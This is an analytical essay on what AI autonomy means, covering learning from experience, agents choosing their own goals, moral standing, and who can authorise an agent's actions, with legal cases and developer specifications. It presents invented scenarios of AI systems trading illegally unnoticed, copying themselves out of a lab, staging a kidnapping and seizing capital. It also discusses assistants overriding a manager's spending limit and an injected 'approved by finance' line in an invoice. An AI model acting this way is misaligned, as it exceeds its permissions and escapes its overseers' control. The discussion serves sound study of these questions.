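The difference is clearer in a maze. The model starts out equally likely to move in any direction and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Its learning rule gives more of the credit to recent moves. At first the model takes several hundred steps to reach the goal, but after training it takes about 15, and the shortest route takes 14. Nobody has to program the route or even know it.

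Built-in knowledge can also make learning possible. In another of Räz's cases, no two arrows are the same colour. A model that stores each coloured arrow separately never improves, because it never sees the same one again. A model with separate categories for colour and direction learns to ignore the colour. Its designers supplied those categories, so building in more knowledge enabled it to learn more for itself. The invoice example is misleading in this respect, because there the assistant's experience can gain weight only if the designer's guess loses it.

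### What acting adds to watching

An assistant could learn a lot just by reading the company's payment records. Suppose they show that suppliers often gave a discount on the next order after a clerk paid their bills early. Early payment may have led to the discounts, or the clerk may have paid early only when she already knew that a supplier was generous. More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. But if the assistant pays a random selection of bills early, and discounts follow more often than for the other bills, it has good evidence that early payment causes them. The clerk's private knowledge can't explain the result, because the assistant chose the bills at random.

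This works only if the assistant keeps its own choices separate from the clerk's when it draws conclusions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong otherwise, using an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model that has learned from many such games can correctly infer that the prize is in box 1 when it sees the expert open box 1.

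Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it will calculate that the prize must be in box 1, and it would have reached the same certainty about box 2. The correct probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a delusion, and avoid it by treating the model's action as an intervention, which the notation *do* marks:

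- watching the expert: P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1
- choosing for itself: P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

An intervention can be evidence about what happens afterwards, but not about what was already the case. If a model opens a box and finds a frog, it may learn what was in the box from seeing the frog, but not from having opened the box.

Over many rounds, the mistake can stop a model from learning at all. Ortega and colleagues simulate a choice among five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treated its own choices as an expert's settled on a bad machine in two of three runs, while one that treated them as interventions came to favour the best machine in all three. Three runs of each are too few to prove much, but the pattern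 fits the arithmetic. When the first model picks a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the machine then fails to pay, the model divides those odds by only 3, so they double even after a loss.

Treating actions as evidence does little harm if what the model observes already reveals what the expert knew, for instance because the clerk wrote "generous supplier" on the file. But Ortega and colleagues argue that when the expert's reasons stay hidden, no number of recorded demonstrations is generally enough to learn how to act as the expert would. The designer must then either add assumptions about what the expert might have known or have the expert available during training to show what she would have done in the situations the model gets into.

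### The current case for learning from experience

Modern language models begin with knowledge from text that people wrote. In Russell and Norvig's terms, this counts as built-in knowledge, though no designer had most of it in mind. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could improve a strong agent, and that an agent that only imitates people cannot discover what people don't know. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning from the effects of their own actions over months or years.

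Developers often train language models by having people rate an answer before anybody has acted on it. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the raters underestimate. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For example, a person who ate the cake can report whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

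Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can take an agent far past its initial data when a computer can check every attempt, but weaker evidence about ordinary work. *Echo* (2026) describes open-ended settings in which the agent collects a great deal of experience but gets no automatic signal of whether an action achieved what the user wanted. For example, an assistant that pays a forged invoice may never find out, though it will soon find out about a late fee.

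Agents can still learn from their actions without a reward, according to experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. They started with records of experts doing tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. At each step in a record, a language model proposed several other actions, and the researchers ran these and saved the results, including any error messages. They then used the results to train the model in two ways. In one, the model was trained to predict what each action would lead to before it learned to copy the expert. In the other, it wrote explanations of why the expert's action had worked out better than its own, and was trained on those.

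Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight test environments, but the gains varied widely. On the shopping site, practice at prediction raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a harder set of web tasks, it raised the same model's rate only from 6.1% to 8.5%. A larger model's success rate on the shopping site fell from 47.3% to 25.0% when it trained on explanations of the expert's actions that it wrote without trying any alternatives. When the explanations drew on observed results, the rate rose from 47.3% to 58.2%. This suggests that the benefit came from seeing what the actions did, and not merely from writing more text about them.

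These agents still relied heavily on human knowledge. The researchers told the model that the expert's action was the better one and asked it only to explain why. They could also try several actions from the same starting point, which is possible on a test website but not with a real bank account. A company can't pay an invoice in three different ways to see which works best, and some mistakes an agent makes while learning are permanent.

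### Unattended programs and supervised learners

The most obvious objection is that a fixed program can run unsupervised for years. The company's rent script learns nothing, but most people would still say that it runs autonomously. Russell and Norvig note that "autonomous" has also come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle", and say that they are using the word in a stronger sense. On their definition, the script is not autonomous, and Steels would call it automatic. This is a choice about how to use a word, but the script does have the weakness that their definition emphasizes. If the landlord changes banks, it will keep paying into the old account, much as the beetle keeps plugging its nest with nothing.

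Conversely, a learner may need approval for everything it does. Suppose the assistant has learned from thousands of payments which suppliers offer discounts and when, but the finance manager has to approve each payment. The assistant has a lot of learned autonomy, because its proposals come from its own experience, but almost no operational independence. The word "stronger" is therefore misleading if it suggests that an agent autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense must also be unsupervised.

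Approval can also limit what a learner can find out. If the manager rejects a payment, the assistant never sees what would have happened. If she lets it pay early only when she privately knows that the supplier is generous, the discounts that follow are poor evidence that early payment earns them. The assistant proposed the payments, but she decided which ones went ahead using knowledge it didn't have, so its data has the same flaw as the clerk's records. A company that wants the assistant to learn from supervised work should at least have the manager record her reasons.

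The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists autonomy and adaptiveness separately. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, may show adaptiveness after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" means that a system can meet the definition without adapting at all.

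Adaptiveness in the Act is narrower than learned autonomy. If a program learns to solve a maze by trial and error and its developers turn off learning before they sell it, its behaviour comes from its own experience, but it does not adapt after deployment. The difference matters to regulators because a system that keeps changing may no longer be the one they approved. Recital 12 also excludes systems that only follow rules defined solely by people, so the rent script would probably not count as an AI system, however long it runs unattended.

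### The designer's choice of reward

An agent may learn all of its behaviour in pursuit of a goal that its designer set. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) describes today's autonomous agents this way. Designers give them objectives, rewards or other measures of performance, and the agents learn behaviour that does well by those measures but that nobody can fully predict.

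In the textbook's design for a learning agent, according to the notes on *Intelligent Agents*, a critic scores the agent's performance against a fixed standard, and a learning component uses the scores to improve how the agent chooses its actions. The agent needs a critic because its percepts alone don't show whether it is succeeding. For example, it can't tell whether a bank balance of $4,000 is good or bad unless something specifies what the balance is for.

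Silver and Sutton suggest a way to reduce the designer's control over the reward. A user would state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on signals like heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback would then adjust the network, so that people could correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm. This may well be safer than a fixed reward, though Silver and Sutton accept that it can't guarantee perfect alignment. But it mostly moves the choice of aim from the designer to the user. The agent would still be working to satisfy the user, an aim it had not chosen for itself.

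A defender of learned autonomy can accept all this. People didn't choose to feel hunger or pain, but we still regard a cook's skill as her own. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though the people around it supply part of that experience. Likewise, the assistant's knowledge of its suppliers can be its own even though the company decided that it should keep costs down. This reply supports the claim that the agent's methods are its own, but not that its goals are. If the company has told the assistant to minimise late fees, it will get better at avoiding them with experience, but it won't learn that the company should have cared more about keeping its suppliers, however many payments it makes.

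## Autonomy as choosing one's own goals and rules

On a third view, an agent is autonomous only if it can choose its own goals and rules. The assistant would be doing this if it decided, without anyone telling it to, that keeping suppliers mattered more than avoiding late fees, and began to pay small firms first.

### Two filters against influence

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) describes how to design an agent that controls its own mind. Castelfranchi separates executive autonomy, which concerns how the agent carries out a task, from motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals it has. An assistant that pays bills has some executive autonomy if it can choose between a card and a bank transfer. To have motivational autonomy, it would need a say in whether paying bills is its goal.

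The design places two filters between the agent and anyone who tries to influence it, one of which protects its beliefs. If a supplier emails new bank details, the assistant checks whether the information is relevant and credible before storing it. Castelfranchi adds that nobody can change an agent's beliefs with promises or threats. A supplier can give the assistant a reason to pay early by offering a 5% discount, but offering a discount for believing that a forged invoice is genuine would achieve nothing, because the offer isn't evidence about the invoice.

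The other filter protects the agent's goals. In Castelfranchi's design, an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only when doing so serves an interest of its own, as when a clerk processes invoices for a wage. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, says that agent x adopts y's goal if x wants y to achieve it for as long as x believes that y wants to. So if the assistant has adopted the manager's goal of paying a bill, it drops that goal once it believes she has changed her mind.

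Despite the filters, others can still change the agent's goals by changing its beliefs. For example, a supplier who convinces the assistant that deliveries are about to stop will probably get paid sooner. *Bounded autonomy* notes that such influence can even lead an agent to adopt a goal against its own interests.

It is also unclear what interests of its own an invoice assistant would have. If the company built it with pleasing the company as its only interest, every request from the company would pass the goal filter. The assistant would then be autonomous from the company's suppliers but not from the company.

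### Autonomous from whom, and for what

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, generalise this point. They treat autonomy as a relation between an agent, a goal, a resource needed for the goal, and whoever or whatever might control that resource. The agent is autonomous from another agent, or from its environment, if it doesn't depend on them for the resource. A claim that an agent is autonomous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies from whom or what, and for which goal and resource. For example, the assistant may depend on nobody to read an invoice but depend on the bank to pay it.

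An agent can be autonomous in its means, its goals or the norms it follows, and autonomy in one doesn't guarantee autonomy in the others. Castelfranchi and Falcone also consider how much discretion an agent has in a delegated task, so their theory covers both operational independence and self-government. They add that belonging to an organisation can both reduce and increase autonomy. A company's rules restrict its AI assistant, for example, but the company's account lets the assistant pay bills it couldn't pay alone.

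### What norm autonomy does to permission

An agent with norm autonomy can recognise a prohibition as a reason not to act and still break it, but it cannot exceed a spending limit that the bank enforces.

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that norms give people new goals as well as ruling out some actions and permitting others. For instance, a rule to report suspicious invoices should make the assistant start looking for them, which a spending limit could not do.

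Agents can take account of a rule in different ways. Suppose the bank doesn't enforce the manager's $500 limit, and one assistant treats breaking it as equivalent to losing $50. It will pay a $2,000 invoice to avoid a $60 late fee, but not to avoid a $40 one. This assistant recognises the prohibition, but assigns breaking it a dollar value that the manager never agreed to. Another assistant accepts that the manager is entitled to set the limit, and leaves the invoice unpaid in both cases. It might still break the rule in an emergency, such as when the company that maintains the fire alarms is about to disconnect them.

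Permission also has a smaller role for an agent like this than in access-control software. When the manager permits a payment, she withdraws her own objection to it, but the assistant may still decline to pay, for example because it decides the invoice is unfair. If she later withdraws the permission, she gives the assistant a reason to stop, but it may not find that reason sufficient. A company that needs to be certain that a limit will hold should therefore have the bank enforce it as well.

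Seeing how the assistant weighed the rule would help the company. *BOID* (Pandzic, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) describes a design for agents that represent desires and obligations explicitly and reason from them to decide which goals to adopt. With a record of this reasoning, the manager could in principle tell whether an assistant had overridden her prohibition or misread it, which she could not tell from the payment alone.

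### Goals that come from motivations

Luck, d'Inverno and Steve Munroe call anything an agent if it serves somebody's goal, so a knife is the diner's agent for cutting a steak. They define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals, from what they call motivations. They base this definition on a regress, since if every agent got its goals from another agent, nothing would explain where the goals started. Steels required only that an autonomous system form its own behaviour.

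A motivation doesn't specify anything to achieve. For example, greed isn't a goal, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno represent each motivation as a triple

⟨m, v, b⟩

where m is the kind of motivation, v is its current strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed. As an illustration, suppose the assistant has a motivation of thrift whose strength can vary, and acts on it only above 0.7. A month before an invoice is due, the strength is 0.4 and nothing happens. As the due date approaches it rises to 0.8, and the assistant looks for the goal that would do most to lower it. It settles on paying the invoice, and once it has paid, the strength falls again.

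Nobody can simply assign a goal to an agent that is autonomous in this sense. Others have to persuade it that the goal would serve its motivations, and it can refuse. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that controlling such an agent from outside is impossible by definition, though its designers can choose the motivations that will guide it. The agent can also submit to someone else's authority if that suits its interests, much as people defer to experts, and remain autonomous. Luck and d'Inverno warn that this kind of autonomy could be very dangerous in a system that controls missiles.

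However, the definition is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The motivations are innate, and the agent retrieves its goals from a stored collection rather than inventing them. If a programmer wrote both the motivation of thrift and the list of goals that serve it, the assistant would still qualify as autonomous, even though the programmer had in effect decided what it would want. A stricter test of self-government would require that the assistant could come to reject thrift.

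### Whether a rational agent would change its final goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, applies this stricter test. Following Kant, he takes autonomy to be the capacity to give oneself the law. He argues that an AI system could in principle have this capacity, but doesn't claim that anyone can build such a system today. His opponents include Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about AI risk and hold that a rational agent will keep whatever final goal it starts with. A final goal is one that the agent doesn't pursue as a means to another.

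Totschnig calls their argument the finality argument. Suppose the assistant's final goal is to minimise late fees, and it considers replacing this with the goal of keeping suppliers happy. It predicts $100 in late fees next year if it keeps its goal and $400 if it changes. It judges both futures by its present goal, so it gives the suppliers' happiness no weight and rates the change as $300 worse. No higher goal could justify the change either, because a final goal has no goal above it.

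If the argument is right, it gives reason for both fear and hope. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI system whose final goal is to make paper clips becomes vastly more capable than people and converts the whole universe into paper clips. But a system whose final goal is to serve humanity would pursue that goal just as persistently.

People sometimes change their deepest aims, as when somebody gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a muddle of competing drives, so they never had a truly final goal. Another objection is that refusing ever to reconsider a goal is a sign of stupidity. Bostrom answers that an artificial mind needn't share this human judgement. Totschnig concedes that both replies have some force.

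Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its understanding of the world, which determines, among other things, what the goal means. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip is still a paper clip once the AI system has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If the system decides that it isn't, it has no reason to convert the universe into such objects. Technical definitions don't remove the problem, because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If an eighteenth-century chemist had left us instructions to conserve phlogiston, which we now know doesn't exist, we would have to decide how to interpret them.

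Totschnig also argues that an agent's understanding of the world determines whether it considers a goal valid. An AI system with a general understanding would know what goals are, including that a goal has force only if some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals it found valid. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the will, but Totschnig thinks that on each account we should expect the system to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

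The argument about meaning shows convincingly that designers can't permanently determine an agent's behaviour by fixing the wording of its goal. But reinterpreting a goal isn't quite the same as choosing one. If a manager tells a clerk to treat suppliers fairly, and he gradually comes to understand fairness better, he is still following her instruction. Totschnig says that for all practical purposes we must count an AI system's reinterpretation as full autonomy. That is reasonable if the question is whether designers can predict what the system will do, but less convincing if the question is whether it governs itself.

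The argument about validity would establish more, but an agent could understand that nothing justifies its goal and still pursue it. The assistant might explain why people think a company should treat its suppliers well, and still care only about late fees. Bostrom thinks almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so he would deny that understanding values leads an agent to adopt them. Totschnig calls his own argument incontrovertible, which seems too strong. He also concludes that the fear of a paper-clip AI is unfounded, but showing that such a system may change its goal doesn't show that it will.

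The finality argument also assumes an agent that can predict the effects of its actions perfectly, as the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. No real agent can do this, so one might change its own goal without foreseeing it. An agent with limited time may also settle for an action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, and Dennis thinks such agents might occasionally change their goals on purpose. This seems right, but only the deliberate changes bear on self-government. An assistant that corrupts its own goal by accident is not governing itself, any more than a man is when a head injury changes his tastes.

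Dennis also doubts that a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. Suppose an AI system's final goal is to serve humanity, and it makes paper clips until there are enough, then turns to something more useful. Most people would probably call it fully autonomous, although that goal never changes. If designers could give an AI system values that it couldn't alter, it might be both autonomous and reliably friendly. Totschnig thinks we can't keep control of such a system, but that conclusion depends on the system finding its own values.

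Both sides measure future AI against people. The ethicist Segerdahl (2022) suspects that the aim of discussions like Totschnig's is to project the right human self-image onto AI, and asks whether that aim makes sense.

### Desires, inferred goals and reflective goals

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Benthall (2014), in *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design*, distinguishes three:

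- desires: the goals that the agent represents internally and uses to plan
- empirical goals: the goals that an observer might infer from watching its behaviour over a long time
- reflective goals: the goals it would settle on if it went through some process of modifying its own goals

In the dispute over final goals, the finality argument implies that a rational agent's reflective goals will match its desires, but Totschnig expects them to differ.

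Benthall objects to the common argument that, because some utility function (a numerical score for every possible outcome) can describe any agent's behaviour, every agent must have one. At most, this shows that an observer can ascribe empirical goals to the agent, which needn't represent them. Benthall gives the example of an AI system that acts with compassion towards all beings but can't represent the goal that would describe its behaviour, because that goal is too complex. This system wouldn't be autonomous under Benthall's definition, which requires an agent to plan from represented desires.

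The distinction also shows that self-government would be hard to detect. If the assistant has paid small suppliers first for a year, it may have concluded that they need the money more, or it may sort invoices from smallest to largest. Benthall thinks that in many cases nobody could work out even an agent's empirical goals from its behaviour, and its reflective goals are presumably harder to infer.

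### Whether the goals are ever the machine's own

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and even set some, but argues that the ones they set are only sub-goals. Popa's example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. If the data are ambiguous, it may deliberately overestimate the risk of self-harm and suggest a helpline. Nobody chose that response for that user, but it makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help. Popa would say the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce, since researchers might give them that ability to avoid making each generation by hand.

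The conclusion matters to Popa because it affects who is responsible. If the program fails a patient, Popa holds its designers and programmers responsible, and possibly the medical staff who thought it suitable for her, but never the program.

Where a goal came from doesn't determine whether the agent can now reject it. Children get many of their goals from their parents and later give some of them up. Popa replies in part that an organism's goals, such as survival, come from nature and nurture, while a machine's come from a research programme. The origins do differ, but Totschnig's argument is about what an agent might do with its goals afterwards. Popa has a stronger argument about the systems of the time, citing a 2019 review which found that most approaches to building autonomous agents didn't show the agents identifying their own goals. That review is now too old to be strong evidence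 about current agents.

Popa's view of responsibility is compatible with the idea that a machine could revise its goals. We could still hold a company responsible for deciding to release such a system.

### What the label settles about risk

For somebody worried about harm, the question of whose goals an agent has may be less important than it seems. Consider four imagined systems in 2028:

1. A financial firm tells a language model to trade with the funds it has been given. The model profits by trading ahead of the firm's own customers, which is illegal, and nobody notices.
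2. A terrorist group asks a model to plan a blackmail operation. To check that its plan would work, the model arranges a trial kidnapping without telling the group, which then abandons the plan and leaves the victim locked in a room.
3. Safety testers ask a model to build an autonomous version of itself. It copies itself out of the laboratory, and the copy concludes from what people have written about autonomous AI that it is supposed to be malevolent.
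4. The builders of a system tell it to choose its own goals. It does, and ends up controlling almost all the world's capital.

All four systems do serious harm, though only the fourth clearly chooses its own goals, and even that system is following an instruction. If following an instruction means that a system isn't autonomous, then none of the four is autonomous, but that doesn't make them any safer. The cases are invented, so they aren't evidence of how likely such harm is, but they do show that a system can be dangerous without governing itself.

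A defender of self-government can accept this, because the view is about what autonomy is, not which machines are dangerous. The distinction may still help people choose a remedy. The trading firm could have prevented its problem with a narrower permission and better checks. The builders of the fourth system let it choose its own goals, so they could not have used a list of permitted goals to know in advance what they were allowing.

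### If self-government earns respect

People usually think that a self-governing person has a claim to run her own life. If an artificial agent could govern itself, it might have a similar claim. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that an agent could have such a claim even if it had no feelings.

Mogensen imagines an agent called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She can reflect on what to do, judges fairly reliably what is worthwhile, acts on her judgements and knows enough about the world. Nobody has manipulated her in a way that would make her values not her own. Mogensen claims that these conditions are enough for autonomy, not that all of them are necessary. But Artemis feels no pleasure, pain or emotion, so he argues that nothing can benefit or harm her.

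In Mogensen's view, others could still wrong her. Some of what we owe people is respect for their choices rather than concern for their welfare. For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein would do him good. Mogensen also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers about Vulcans, who are conscious but have no feelings. Killing any number of them to give a hamster a treat seems monstrous. Mogensen argues that the best explanation is that their autonomy gives them moral standing.

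Since the Vulcans are conscious, this intuition doesn't show that an unconscious agent would have the same claim. Mogensen leaves that question open. He discusses theories on which autonomy requires consciousness, but doesn't commit to one.

By this argument, if the assistant were like Artemis, the company might need the assistant's permission as well as giving it permission, for instance before rewriting its values. However, this wouldn't entitle the assistant to spend more of the company's money, because its authority to make payments is a separate question from respect for its autonomy. A human accountant governs herself too, and still needs approval to pay a $2,000 invoice. Mogensen similarly separates respect from aid. Somebody who needs money for food has a claim on us that he wouldn't have if he wanted it for his church, even if the church matters more to him.

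In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that building an AI assistant that wants only to serve would impair its autonomy. He considers future AI systems that matter morally, are about as intelligent as people, enjoy serving, and could leave at any time but never want to. Every desire of such a servant derives from someone else's. For example, it wants to vacuum because a person wants a clean room. Bales compares it with Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servant, she still has some desires of her own.

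Bales also objects that the servant's makers chose its desires for their own benefit and left it no others that might lead it to change. He doesn't object merely because the desires have an outside cause, since everybody's do. He also doesn't object to breeding labradors that love to fetch, because a labrador wants plenty of things that its owner doesn't.

One reply is that the servant has nothing to complain about, since it has a happy life and would otherwise not exist. Bales answers with an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. This is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. The comparison is effective, but Bales also assumes that autonomy depends partly on how others relate to us and on how we came to have our desires. Both assumptions are disputed. He claims only that impairing autonomy is a strong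 reason against creating such servants, though other reasons could outweigh it.

If Bales is right, a company can learn very little about whether a task is acceptable from a willing servant's agreement to do it, because the company made sure that the servant would agree. Bales sets aside how we should treat servants that already exist, and Mogensen's account doesn't settle this either. A servant with values that it can't shed may fail Mogensen's condition about manipulation, but he doesn't claim that the condition is necessary, so failing it doesn't show that we owe the servant no respect. It would also be odd if a company could escape a duty to respect its assistant's autonomy by impairing that autonomy from the start.

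Developers could avoid the problem by not trying to build such agents. *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs* defends restricting semi-autonomous systems in ways that put human interests first, but only as long as we don't aim to build technology with human-level autonomy. A company that accepted this view could keep setting the invoice assistant's limits entirely for the company's benefit if it gave up any aim of making the assistant self-governing.

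## Who can give an agent permission

An instruction gives an agent permission only if the person giving it has authority over that act. The finance manager can set the assistant's limits because the company gave her that job. If a visitor to the office told the assistant to pay a bill, even in exactly the words she would use, his instruction would not give the assistant permission to pay it.

Legal systems usually specify who holds such authority, how they must exercise it and what it covers. Sileno and colleagues take this division from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The finance manager might hold the right post and still fail to permit a payment, because company rules require written approval and she gave only spoken approval. Her authority also comes from somebody else, so if the board lets her approve at most $1,000, she can't permit a $2,000 payment, however clearly she says it.

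### Four approvals for one invoice

Suppose the assistant may pay invoices under $500 by itself, and a cleaning firm sends one for $2,000.

In the simplest case, the account holder allows the payment. The account belongs to the company, so permission must come from someone who can approve payments for the company, such as a finance manager with a $2,000 limit. The assistant may then pay this invoice, but its limit for other invoices is still $500.

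Now suppose a sales employee without signing rights tells the assistant to pay. His message doesn't authorize the payment, but it is useful evidence, since he may know that the cleaners did the work, and it gives the assistant a reason to ask the manager. The assistant has access to the bank and he doesn't, so he could use the assistant to do what the company wouldn't let him do himself. Computer security specialists call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

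In another case, the invoice contains the line "Approved by finance, pay immediately". The supplier has no authority over the company's money and can't gain any by claiming that someone else approved the payment. If the manager did approve it, the permission comes from her, and the line on the invoice is at most a report of it. The assistant should check that report against a record the supplier can't edit, such as the company's approval system.

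Finally, the assistant may infer that the manager would agree, because she has approved the same firm's $2,000 bill every month for a year. Her past messages, properly interpreted, may amount to a standing approval, in which case the assistant already has permission. But if she has decided each bill separately, the assistant can only predict that she would approve this one too. If such predictions are right 95% of the time and the assistant acts on 200 of them a year, it will make about ten payments that she would have refused. She would also lose the chance to use information the assistant lacks, for example that she is about to dismiss the cleaners.

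### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because a model receives text from many sources at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, sets out a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user, and finally default guidelines that developers and users can change. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat an instruction inside an invoice as information about the invoice. Someone higher in the chain can give such a source authority, for instance by telling the model to follow the instructions in a particular file. There is a newer edition from August 2026, but the changes highlighted in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*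 (2026) concern other matters, such as how models should relate to teenagers.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Anthropic has the highest authority, and operators normally get more trust than users. The order isn't strict, because users have some protections that an operator can't remove. An operator can give users more trust than usual, but not more than the operator has. As in the Model Spec, instructions in documents and search results count only as information.

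Both rankings settle the case of the message inside the invoice, but not that of the sales employee. If he and the finance manager type into the same application, both are users, and the model can't identify which of them has signing rights unless the operator has supplied that information. The rankings also concern whose instructions a model should follow, not who owns the money. A software firm that sells the assistant to the company ranks above the company's staff in the chain of command, but it has no authority over the company's bank account. A company that wants the assistant to respect signing rights therefore has to build them into the application.

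### Limits that nobody stated

The two documents differ more on what an agent may do when its instructions don't address an action. The Model Spec requires a model acting on its own to stay within the *scope of autonomy* set by its instructions. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including how much it may spend), and when it must stop for approval. Part of the scope can come from context, such as the normal practice of a profession. But if neither the instructions nor the context covers opening a line of credit, the model should not open one to pay its bills on time.

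Anthropic's constitution relies more on the model's judgement of what its principals would want. If an operator has set Claude up to answer questions about one piece of software and a user asks a general programming question, Claude should usually help. It can treat the operator's silence almost as permission, because the operator would probably be happy for it to answer. For high-stakes actions that Claude takes by itself, the constitution rules out anything its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

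This last test can rule out a payment the manager would refuse, even if she has never mentioned the subject, but her likely approval isn't enough to permit one. The two approaches would probably lead to the same decision on the $2,000 invoice, since it exceeds the limit she set. They could lead to different decisions on a $300 invoice from a supplier in a country the company has never dealt with. Under the Model Spec, the assistant would ask whether its scope covers foreign suppliers, while under the constitution it would ask what the manager would think of the payment. Asking what she would think lets the assistant handle more unforeseen cases, but it makes the assistant's permissions depend on how well it can predict her.

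### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency has dealt with human versions of these cases for centuries. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from its principal's words or conduct toward it, that the principal wants it to act. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes about the agent, and that belief must be traceable to the principal.

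Actual authority can be implied. If a human clerk had paid the cleaners $2,000 every month with the manager's knowledge, and she had never objected, he might reasonably conclude that she wanted him to continue. The law would then accept an inference much like the assistant's. But the inference has to start from something the principal said or did, so a clerk who only thought that paying would be good for the company would not have actual authority.

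Apparent authority protects people who can't see a company's internal rules. Suppose a company has told its suppliers that it orders through an AI assistant, and has honoured orders of up to $5,000. It then lowers the limit to $500 and tells nobody outside. If the assistant orders $2,000 of paper, the supplier can probably hold the company to the order, even though the assistant had no permission to place it, unless the supplier knew about the new limit. The assistant's own claim to be authorised would not be enough, because the supplier's belief must rest on something the company did.

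Applying this to software takes care, because the Restatement says that a computer program can't legally be an agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. When a human clerk exceeds his authority, the company can sometimes argue that the act was his and not the company's. That defence may be harder to make when software placed the order, because the software is the company's own instrument.

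### When the user agrees and the website refuses

More than one party may have authority over the same act. A shopper can decide who uses her Amazon account on her behalf, and Amazon can decide who uses its computers. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that shoppers had authorized but Amazon had not. The assistant, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, can log in to a user's account, compare products and place orders. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised it as a human visitor, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising.

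The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits unauthorised access to protected computers. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission but "without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the central question was whether the user's consent was enough, and that the judge decided at this stage that it was not.

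She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals about a company that kept entering Facebook accounts, with the users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared this with someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then goes to the bank with a shotgun. The friend's consent gives him a right to the contents of the box, but the bank can still keep him out of the building.

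The Ninth Circuit put Judge Chesney's order on hold within days and overturned it on 4 August. It held that the users accessed Amazon, with Perplexity's software as their tool, and that Perplexity itself did not. The court thereby rejected a suggestion that Stockopedia reports Judge Eric Tung made during the argument, that the user might be handing Perplexity a key with which Perplexity then entered Amazon's computers. SCC Online (2026) reports that the court read the plain language of the Act as suggesting that the assistant can't "access" the servers either. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court's observation that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and relies on those servers and on the user for direction.

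Under the court's reasoning, the user is the one entering the site, so Amazon has no second visitor to refuse under this Act. The court therefore did not decide whether a user's consent outweighs a website's refusal. The argument also depends on the assistant's lack of independence, because an agent that started shopping unasked would be harder to describe as the user's tool. The ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, so it did not end the case.

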